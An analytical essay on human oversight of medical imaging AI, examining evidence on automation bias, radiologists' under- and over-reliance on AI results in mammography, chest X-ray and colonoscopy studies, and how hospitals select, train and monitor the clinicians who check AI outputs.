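Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's all-clears and 84% of its flags. They rejected 2% to 3% of all-clears throughout. The share of flags they rejected fell from 30% in the first year to about 12% by the second, then roughly levelled off.

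These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because no independent panel established which patients really had a clot. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% after the AI was introduced, more than chance would explain, though deaths within a year barely changed. The study's report that patient deaths did not change therefore doesn't quite match its data. The AI probably didn't cause this rise, because the later period includes the Covid-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. But these changes also mean that a before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI was harmless.

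Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often each radiologist held the cursor over the AI's preview after a flag. They divided the radiologists into four groups of about 38.

| Share of flags the radiologist inspected | Agreement with flags |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Moderate users agreed with the AI most, at 91%. The researchers suggest that the lowest-use group bypassed the tool, that the highest-use group examined its evidence critically, and that moderate use may be a "sweet spot". That interpretation is generous, because high agreement would be a bad sign if moderate users were accepting the AI's flags after only a quick glance.

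Cause and effect may also be reversed, since a radiologist who already doubts a flag has more reason to inspect it. The averages weight every radiologist equally, whether they read a handful of scans or hundreds, so a few who read only a handful could shift a group's result.

### Learning or deference?

Radiologists may have accepted more flags because they learned that the AI was usually right, or because they began checking it less carefully, which would be automation bias. Either change would lower the rejection rate.

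Suppose the AI flags 100 scans a year, of which 80 show a real clot. In the first year, radiologists reject 30 flags, of which 15 are false alarms and 15 are real clots. In the second year, they reject 12.

| | Real clots missed | False alarms accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Second year, after learning | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Second year, after deferring | 6 | 14 | 20 |

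If the clinicians have learned, all 12 rejections are false alarms, and errors fall from 20 to eight. If they have only become more agreeable, the 12 might be six false alarms and six real clots. They would then make as many errors as before, but nine fewer patients would go home with an untreated clot, and nine more would take blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, for a clot they don't have. The hospital's records would show the same drop in rejections, from 30% to 12%, in either case.

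The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so accepting 18 more flags in every 100 should have added about two diagnoses per 100 scans. Yet radiologists diagnosed a clot in about 10% of scans both before and after the rollout, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no shift over time. Monthly rates varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide a change of that size. The flags themselves may also have changed, for instance because the software raised fewer false alarms or because the mix of hospitals was different. Three sites started in 2019 and the others joined later, so the second-year average may partly reflect new sites and people.

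Among the most sceptical radiologists in each year, rejection rates fell until the second year and then partly recovered. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much for a time and then begun to judge more independently. This is possible, but no easier to prove than the other explanations.

The health system could settle much of this by having specialists re-read a few hundred flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's results. Researchers can also test for deference directly by showing readers wrong AI results.

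### What the follow-up scans can tell

Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. These repeat scans give only limited evidence of who was right when a radiologist rejected the AI's flag, because the published percentages imply that this had happened at the first scan in only about 26 of the patients who returned. At the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 17 of them and both found one in eight. In none of them did a radiologist reject the AI's flag again.

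The eight cases are worrying because the AI may have been right and the radiologist wrong, but a new clot could also have formed in the meantime.

In about 48 of the returning patients, only the radiologist had seen a clot on the first scan. In 26 of them (54%), neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan. The radiologist may still have been right the first time, since treatment can dissolve a clot. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of the patients who returned.

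The patients who were rescanned are also a selected group, because patients return when they are still ill or a doctor has doubts. About 9% came back if only the radiologist had seen a clot, compared with 3.5% if both the radiologist and the AI had found nothing. The rest had no second scan. The analysis also pools all the years, so it can't show whether the flags that radiologists rejected were more often false in the second year than in the first. A hospital can use these scans to find cases to review, but not to determine whether its staff are learning or deferring to the AI.

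### What optional use costs and what it reveals

None of these studies compares optional with required use, but the German data allow a rough estimate of how many more cancers could have been found if radiologists had used the AI when they chose not to. The software also analysed the control group's mammograms, and its safety net would have issued warnings for 3,140 of them. In the AI group, warnings on 3,959 examinations led to 204 cancer diagnoses after radiologists accepted them. At the same rate, warnings in the control group could have led to about 160 more diagnoses. Some of those cancers might have been harmless, and the estimate assumes that the two sets of examinations were alike.

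The effect on accuracy depends on which examinations clinicians read without the AI. The German readers used the AI for 59% of examinations tagged as normal and 53% of the others, so they went without it slightly more often where it could have helped. A hospital that tracks only how often staff use the AI would miss this difference.

However, the radiologists had sensible reasons for switching away from Vara's viewer. It initially lacked a zoom function they relied on for difficult mammograms, so requiring it from the first day might have reduced accuracy. Because they were free to switch, their choices exposed the problem, and Vara added the function during the study. A hospital that makes use compulsory needs another way to find out about such problems.

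A direct test would randomly assign radiologists to have no AI, to have it available, or to have to use it for every examination. The analysis should then compare everyone in each group, including those who could use the AI but never opened it. This avoids the distortion in the invented example. It also fits the decision a hospital faces, because a manager can choose whether to offer the software but not which scans a radiologist will use it for. The trial should run for at least two years. If the American researchers had stopped after one, they would have reported that radiologists reject nearly a third of the AI's flags.

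## How well do clinicians catch the AI's errors when they must check every case?

Clinicians can miss an AI's errors even when a law or hospital protocol requires them to check every result. In experiments, radiologists have often accepted the AI's mistakes, and have also failed to benefit from much of its correct advice.

In the invented screening programme, the AI flags 54 of the 60 cancers, and this time the reader accepts all 54. The other six are among the 9,300 examinations that the AI did not flag. If the reader finds 80% of these six cancers, the total detected is 58.8. If the reader has come to rely on the AI and finds only 30% of them, the total is 55.8.

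Readers who check the AI less carefully therefore miss three more cancers per 10,000 people screened. But 55.8 is still well above the 48 that readers found without AI, so a reader can depend too much on the software and still do better than without it. To judge a mandated check, we need to know how readers do when the AI is right as well as when it is wrong.

The check is also tedious because only one in 1,550 of the examinations the AI has cleared shows cancer, compared with about one in 167 without AI. At 25 seconds per examination, the reader would spend about 65 hours looking for six cancers.

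### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for psychology. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt, as when a reader misses one of the six unflagged cancers. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow.

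Clinicians can also show the opposite tendency and reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. A hospital can have both problems, so urging staff to be more sceptical may lead them to accept less incorrect advice but also to reject more correct advice.

### The 2023 mammography experiment

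The best-known test of automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from a new AI product but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

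| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that when the AI suggested the wrong category, even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, chose the wrong category more often than not. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look worse than it was.

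The drop from about 80% to 20% exaggerates the harm from bad advice because the comparison is with readings that had good advice, and part of the gap is the benefit of that good advice. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital should accept from a real product. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be misled, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

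Wrong AI advice can also lead a clinician who has read the image correctly to choose the wrong plan for the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had still chosen the right BI-RADS category, they changed their plan for the patient to fit the estimate, an error that a hospital would miss if it audited only the reading.

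### Where readers look when the AI misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included many cases the product got wrong: 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged.

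Readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. At those rates, readers in the hypothetical programme would find 4.3 of the six unflagged cancers without the AI and 2.3 with it, or two fewer per 10,000 people.

The readers also paused to look at something slightly less often while reading these cancers, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Taib told Diagnostic Imaging that the readers had searched less and so overlooked the cancers (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). But about one fewer pause every half minute hardly seems enough to explain why they missed so many more cancers. Perhaps they also looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them, in which case telling readers to search harder would not fix the problem.

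On the healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, the opposite of what Dratsch and colleagues would lead us to expect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read it without the AI, but only two did after seeing the AI's marks, which had scores of 35% at most. The low scores may have reassured them.

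The order of the rounds could also explain both results. Every reader did the unaided round first. If they were less willing to recall anyone the second time, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms whatever the AI showed. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have tested this. The study was also small, used one company's software, and tested readers who were new to working with AI.

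An earlier eye-tracking study had a better result. At Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, according to Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*. With AI, they detected cancer more accurately and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025). The two studies are compatible, because software that steers radiologists towards one area gives them more time to find a cancer there but less time to find one elsewhere.

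Radiologists can overlook large, unexpected objects in scans even without AI. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and 83% missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

Much less is known about other professions and other kinds of scan. A Welsh study has tested radiologists and reporting radiographers on chest X-rays, each read with and without commercial AI, to see how wrong AI results affect their decisions and confidence (Health Research Authority, *Automation-bias in CXR reporting*). Jenna Allsup, the research radiographer behind the study, said that clinicians respond differently to AI, but in June 2026 she was still writing two papers on the results (RAD Magazine, *The impact on human factors and workforce*, 2026), and no figures seem to have appeared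 since. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no experiment that gave sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan.

### When radiologists ignore good advice

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Agarwal and Moehring and their colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford, estimated the probability of various abnormalities, and decided whether each abnormality needed treatment or follow-up.

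The researchers showed the radiologists either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an AI called CheXpert, or both. Five chest specialists at another hospital had read the same cases, and the researchers treated the average of their opinions as the correct answer.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates about 18% of the way toward them and took 4% longer, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their errors by 4%.

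The average combines gains and losses. Seeing the AI's result helped when it gave a probability close to zero and hurt when the probability was mid-range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

In theory this shouldn't happen, because someone who uses evidence correctly can't do worse, on average, by getting more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's opinion with their own.

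### Two mistakes in combining opinions

The correct method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow with odds. A probability of 40% means odds of two to three, or 0.67. The reader accounts for new evidence by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common that evidence is in people with the disease than in people without it.

Agarwal and colleagues allowed for readers who give too much or too little weight to either source:

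new odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's result)^b × (reader's own odds)^d

A perfect reader would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The best estimates for the radiologists were 0.87 for *d*, the weight on their own opinion, and 0.26 for *b*, the weight on the AI's. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect". Only 16% of the participants said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so the neglect wasn't open distrust.

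The second mistake was to treat the AI's opinion as separate evidence, although the radiologist and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. If two people read the same newspaper report, the second person's account doesn't make the report more likely to be true.

In an invented example, one X-ray in ten shows a cloudy patch that needs treatment, so the odds before anyone looks are one to nine. A reader and the AI each put the probability for one patient at 40%, or odds of two to three. These are six times the starting odds, so the AI's estimate, treated as separate evidence, has a likelihood ratio of six.

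If the AI has detected something the reader overlooked, the reader should multiply their odds of 0.67 (40%) by six, which gives odds of four, or 80%. If the AI has only responded to the same faint shadow, it adds no new information and the reader should stay at 40%. A reader with a *b* of 0.26 multiplies the odds by about 1.6 in either case and reaches about 52% (ignoring the small discount on the reader's own opinion). That is 28 points too low in the first case and 12 points too high in the second.

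A reader can even adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the reader's own estimate is 60% and the AI gives 20%. Since 20% is twice the average, a reader who treats it as separate evidence goes up to about 65%. But if the AI usually gives a patch like this a much higher score when it is real, the estimate should fall.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' readings by whether the second mistake should lead to an error, and compared this with what happened.

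| Effect of treating the AI as separate evidence | Share of readings | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

For comparison, the average error was 22 points. The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference.

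This is an unusually convincing account of why good software may fail to help good readers, but it has limits. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. The AI dates from 2019. The researchers judged accuracy against specialists' opinions, which are not the same as confirmed diagnoses, though the results held up under other definitions of the correct answer.

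More recent evidence on commercial products partly supports this. In a study of four AI tools for chest X-rays, some radiologists read each case six to 17 seconds faster, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased (EMJ, *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*). In a live ultrasound test of AI for thyroid nodules, 20 operators scanned the same five patients and made the right biopsy recommendation 69.8% of the time before seeing the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards (*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*).

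Dratsch's readers leaned heavily on the AI, while Agarwal's gave it about a quarter of the weight it deserved. This may be because Dratsch's readers saw a single definite category, after ten correct ones in a row, and Agarwal's saw a list of probabilities. Dratsch suggested showing probabilities as a safeguard, but the later experiment suggests that this isn't enough, because readers also need to know how to use them.

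### Reading before seeing the AI

A popular remedy is to have clinicians reach their own conclusion before they see the software's result. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, calls this the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*).

His own experiment gives this advice little support. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*). Readers who saw the wrong suggestion first followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). Those who read the mammogram first abandoned a correct reading for the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The difference could easily be due to chance. If anything, the comparison makes reading first look more helpful than it is, because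 some of the 65 errors among readers who saw the suggestion first might have happened without any AI.

Reading first may also make people less willing to change their minds. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This does not help readers who already give the AI too little weight.

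A hospital might still require an initial reading because it leaves a record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* proposes storing the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A department can then count how often the AI led clinicians to change a right answer to a wrong one, or a wrong answer to a right one. These records would have helped explain why American radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's flags over time.

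Reading first also works better if the software then alerts the clinician only when it has a finding to add. The German "safety net" did this with some success, but it can't protect against cancers the AI misses, because it gives no alert for them.

In Pesapane's experiment, heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, helped far more than the order of reading. With them, the error rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. This benefit may not carry over to mistakes the software makes itself. The researchers had altered the AI's category afterwards, so the heatmap may have pointed to the evidence for the original, better answer. When the software makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis. In another experiment, which used deliberately biased AI, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with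 them, a difference that was not statistically significant (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*).

Warnings don't seem to be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, a randomly offered bonus for accuracy had no significant effect.

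### Limits on the daily load

Cervical screening in the United States has a legal workload limit, which radiology lacks. Federal law allows cytotechnologists, the laboratory staff who look for abnormal cells under a microscope, to screen at most 100 slides each in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Within that maximum, a supervisor must set a personal limit for each worker and review it every six months.

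Regulators have adapted the rule to machines that screen slides first. One widely used system picks out 22 areas of each slide for the cytotechnologist to examine. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist examines only those areas, as one if it gets only a full examination, and as one and a half if it gets both. If a fifth of the slides need both, the average slide counts as 0.7, and the cytotechnologist may screen up to 142 a day.

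The workload that regulators allow may be too high. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing cytotechnologist workload above 100 slides per day*, found that people using this system became significantly less accurate above 100 slides a day. The study was small, but it suggests that regulators overestimated how much the machine helps. Having less of each slide to examine doesn't necessarily make it twice as easy to stay alert.

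Nobody seems to have tested a daily limit for clinicians who check AI results on medical images. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers took a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no AI marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more, so clinicians have time for fewer patients when a product marks more areas. A limit based on minutes per examination would account for this, unlike one based only on the number of images. It would also use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, which may be why hospitals have been slow to adopt one.

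### Planted cases

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

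This matters for anyone who must check an AI's all-clears, because so few of them contain cancers. One remedy is to plant more, as airport security does when it inserts pictures of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep staff alert. To raise the share of cancers among the AI's all-clears to 1% in the invented programme, the hospital would have to add 88 to the 9,300 examinations. It would need to use cancers that the AI really misses, since planting obvious tumours that the software would have flagged would train clinicians to look for the wrong cancers. The hospital would also need a foolproof way to remove the planted cases before anyone phoned a patient.

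Some laboratory evidence suggests that planting cases can help clinicians catch more of the AI's errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, had volunteers search simulated baggage X-rays in which weapons were rare. Short bursts of practice in which weapons were common, with feedback on each answer, reduced the number they missed afterwards. No trial seems to have tested whether planted cases make clinicians better at checking AI. Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can plant cases, but they used them only to measure errors.

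### Feedback

Radiologists often don't learn whether they were right, so it is hard for them to judge how much to trust the AI. Feedback seems like the natural remedy for both mistakes radiologists made in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers didn't test it and left it as a question for future research.

*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 140 trials in which health professionals received reports on their own performance. The typical gain was about four percentage points in how often they followed recommended practice. The trials didn't concern AI, and following a guideline is easier to measure than catching a subtle error.

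Feedback also depends on what the hospital records. Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line whenever they disagree with the software, which after a year would show where the tool fails on their own patients. This takes little time, but it can't reveal errors that the radiologist and the software both make. In a trial at five NHS hospitals, the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of 93,326 chest X-rays, and experts carried out 28,000 reviews of these disagreements (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*). Patients with lung cancer typically got a diagnosis about 45 days after the X-ray, but the median was 177 days when the AI and the radiologist had both missed the cancer.

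To find shared errors, a department has to follow up patients or re-read some of the cases on which everyone agreed. Paola Clauser, who wrote an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study, recommends regular tests of the software on a separate set of local images. She warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the system worse.

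### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

All these remedies assume that the checker could have found the disease without help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raised doubts about that. This Polish study looked at four centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After that, doctors did some examinations with AI and some without.

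The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

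This is still far from proof that AI made the doctors worse. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and nearly 1,400 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. Unless the AI didn't help, that suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

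The study also can't show whether the effect lasts or whether it applies to reading scans. A colonoscopist has to steer the camera while inspecting the bowel wall, whereas a radiologist studies an image someone else has taken. No comparable study seems to have tracked radiologists' unaided readings before and after they began using AI. A hospital could do this fairly cheaply by giving its radiologists the same kind of test, without AI, once a year.

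### Dividing the cases instead

If checking works so poorly, people and software could do separate jobs instead. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard who also worked on Agarwal's experiment, argue for this in an editorial that RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes. Rajpurkar says radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves".

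One proposal includes three ways to divide work between radiologists and AI. In the first, the AI begins, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist reads the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, the hospital assigns some cases entirely to the AI, some entirely to radiologists, and the rest to both. A hospital could switch between these arrangements, for example by having the AI go first on night-time chest X-rays and the radiologist go first when trainees are present.

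The third arrangement has the most evidence, though all of it comes from calculations. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should read each X-ray for one type of abnormality, assuming a radiologist's time costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should read almost every X-ray. As that cost rises, radiologists should read more of them, up to half, mostly without seeing the AI's result. At its most accurate, this division of work led to fewer costly errors than radiologists working alone and saved about half of their time.

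In the invented programme, if no one reads the 9,300 examinations the AI has cleared, at most 54 cancers are found. The slack reader found 1.8 more by reading them all, which took about 36 hours per extra cancer. The careful reader found 4.8 more, at about 13 hours each. Whether this reading is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time, and it might not be in a country where scans wait weeks for a report.

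The calculation leaves out how radiologists may respond to having cases sorted by the AI. A radiologist who receives a case from the "uncertain" pile already knows that the AI did not classify it confidently. If software removed half of the normal mammograms from an American programme, the share with cancer would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, wonders whether readers would behave as if it were much higher (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). If they did, they might miss fewer cancers but recall more healthy women.

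The outcome also depends on which AI handles the cases. The radiologist Dr Hong compared four generative models that write chest X-ray reports. The share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%, and the share with invented findings from 5% to 55%, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. These figures rule out letting those models handle any cases alone, but they aren't evidence against software built and tested for the narrower task of recognising normal images. Existing requirements that a person read every scan would still prevent many hospitals from letting any AI handle cases alone.

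Results from breast screening are the hardest to reconcile with Topol and Rajpurkar's argument for separating the roles of clinicians and AI. In Sweden's MASAI trial, sensitivity rose when radiologists read mammograms with the AI's scores and marks. People and software can therefore work well on the same image, at least when the task is narrow and a protocol fixes how they share it. Agarwal and colleagues themselves calculate that many more cases should go to both if radiologists correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own. The argument for separate roles is therefore strongest for staff who have not been taught to combine the two.

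## How are supervisors selected and trained?

At most hospitals, whoever already reads the scans starts checking the AI's results once the software is installed, without being selected for the job. The Chinese company iKang Healthcare is an exception, because it brought in AI and then decided which of its radiologists to keep.

### From 400 radiologists to 160

iKang runs more than 150 clinics across China, and most of its customers come through employers who buy annual health checks for their staff. Gong, Li and Liu describe its reorganisation in a short case study for the University of Hong Kong. Each branch used to have two or three radiologists, who divided the scans between them and did not compare readings. Those in smaller cities saw fewer complicated cases, and accuracy varied from branch to branch.

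iKang began testing AI in a few places in 2021 and extended it to every branch in 2025. The software reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist checks the marks, looks over the rest of the scan and makes the final judgment. The company estimates that this halved reading time. iKang also moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres and cut the number of radiologists from 400 to 160, while still reading about 8 million images a year.

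Each region first estimated its workload from the number of examinations. The company then judged its radiologists on professional ability, past performance, attitude to work, error rate, reliability and seniority. Those who stayed tended to be experienced and have good records. None of the criteria refers to AI, although checking an AI's marks is now a large part of the job.

Faster reading explains only part of the cut. If reading time halved, 200 radiologists could do the work of 400. With 160, each reads about 50,000 images a year instead of 20,000. That is 200 a day over 250 working days. Pooling the work may explain the rest, since a small branch needs a radiologist even on a quiet day, but people may also be working longer. In an eight-hour day, 200 images leaves 2.4 minutes for each. That could be enough for a normal chest X-ray but is very little for a CT scan, if the company counts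 a whole scan as one image.

### Paying people to read carefully

iKang used to base pay mainly on experience and seniority. It couldn't simply add a bonus for accuracy, because paying for suspicious findings would encourage false alarms, and missed disease is rare and often comes to light late. The company now pays higher basic salaries and a bonus for extra reading. It also checks a sample of each person's work, penalises errors and rewards sustained accuracy.

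Sampling is sensible, but it measures individuals poorly when serious errors are rare. Suppose a radiologist reads 50,000 images a year and misses something serious in one of every 1,000, and the company re-reads 2% of the images. The sample would contain one such miss on average, but two or more about a quarter of the time. For a colleague who misses serious findings twice as often, the sample would contain one or none about 40% of the time. Whether a radiologist is penalized for careless reading therefore depends a good deal on luck, even though the bonus for reading more is certain.

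Gong and colleagues report that missed diagnoses and misreadings became less common, that the gap between large and small cities narrowed, and that complaints, already few, fell by about half. These results come largely from the company, and the case study gives no error rates and has no comparison group. Parting with the least accurate radiologists would have raised average accuracy even if the AI had no effect. iKang arranges and pays for a patient's first specialist appointment after a suspicious finding, so it could probably work out how many of its alarms were false, and publishing that figure would be a good start.

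### Do experienced radiologists gain more from AI?

A 2024 analysis of 140 radiologists gives little support to choosing supervisors by seniority. The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, using the same 324 patients as Agarwal and Moehring's experiment. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's estimates were from the specialists' opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI ranged from reducing this error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

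The researchers then used each radiologist's years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI to predict who would benefit. The radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the others improved by 0.09.

Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict who benefited from it either. Someone who does badly on a set of X-rays partly through bad luck will usually do better on the next attempt, with or without AI. The researchers therefore measured skill on one set of patients and the benefit from AI on another. When they used the same patients for both, the weakest readers falsely appeared to gain the most. A hospital that tests its staff before and after introducing AI could easily make this mistake.

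The radiologists who were most accurate without AI were generally the most accurate with it, so iKang's use of error rates makes sense if it wants the best final readings. Seniority is harder to justify, because it matters only if senior people read more accurately, and the company can measure accuracy directly.

The same analysis shows why supervisors need more than general skill. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' opinion, radiologists' errors fell by an average of 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by about 17 points. Gaps that large occurred in only 371 readings, but they are the cases where a hospital most needs its supervisor to disagree with the AI.

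Evidence on the value of experience is still mixed. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 studies, found signs that AI reduces errors particularly for inexperienced readers. This supports giving them the software, but not choosing them to supervise it. Dratsch's and Taib's experiments suggest that wrong AI results can mislead even very experienced readers, so a hospital can't assume that a senior radiologist will catch the software's errors.

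A 2024 analysis recommends measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI in a realistic simulation before deciding who should use it. A test for supervisors should include plenty of cases that the AI gets wrong. Suppose a good candidate catches 70% of these errors and a weak one catches 40%. If the test has 20 errors and candidates must catch at least 12 to pass, about one good candidate in nine would fail and one weak candidate in 18 would pass. If it has only five errors and the pass mark is three, almost a third of weak candidates would pass. The test also needs cases that the AI gets right, because otherwise a candidate could pass by rejecting every result.

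### Super users in English hospitals

In England, eight of the ten regional networks of NHS trusts in a 2025 study planned to use "super users", clinicians who learn an AI system first and then train their colleagues. Some sites also had super users try out the AI before other staff got access. The study, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), followed a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 trusts. The networks chose the software.

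The AI companies ran the super-user sessions that the researchers observed. They demonstrated the software on the hospital's own system, including the highlighted areas and a bar showing how confident the AI was, and showed clinicians how to record whether they agreed with the AI. Above all, they taught that readers must finish their own assessment before opening the AI's report, and that the human reading takes precedence.

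This rule is harder to follow when AI also decides which scans need attention first, as it did in eight of the ten networks. One of them sorted scans into "critical", "high" and "standard". A radiologist who opens an X-ray from the critical list can guess that the AI found something, even without looking at its report, so the reading is only partly independent. Hiding the label would help, but the scan's place in the queue would still be a clue.

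Suppliers are a practical choice to teach the course because they know the product best. But a company has little reason to discuss its product's failures at length, and a super user who hasn't seen them can't tell colleagues about them. Ramsay and colleagues report that some staff had hoped for more hands-on demonstrations and practice cases, and that others still didn't feel confident after the training. Senior clinicians also wanted to know who would be accountable if the AI and the reader both missed something, which the training did not address.

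After a safety review, one hospital decided to keep a formal log of who had completed the training, because its imaging system couldn't restrict access to the AI person by person. Staff recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where there are more users and they change more often. Other sites put the AI on systems that only trained staff could open, which is safer than relying on untrained people to stay away. Neither method shows whether someone who completed the training can spot a wrong result.

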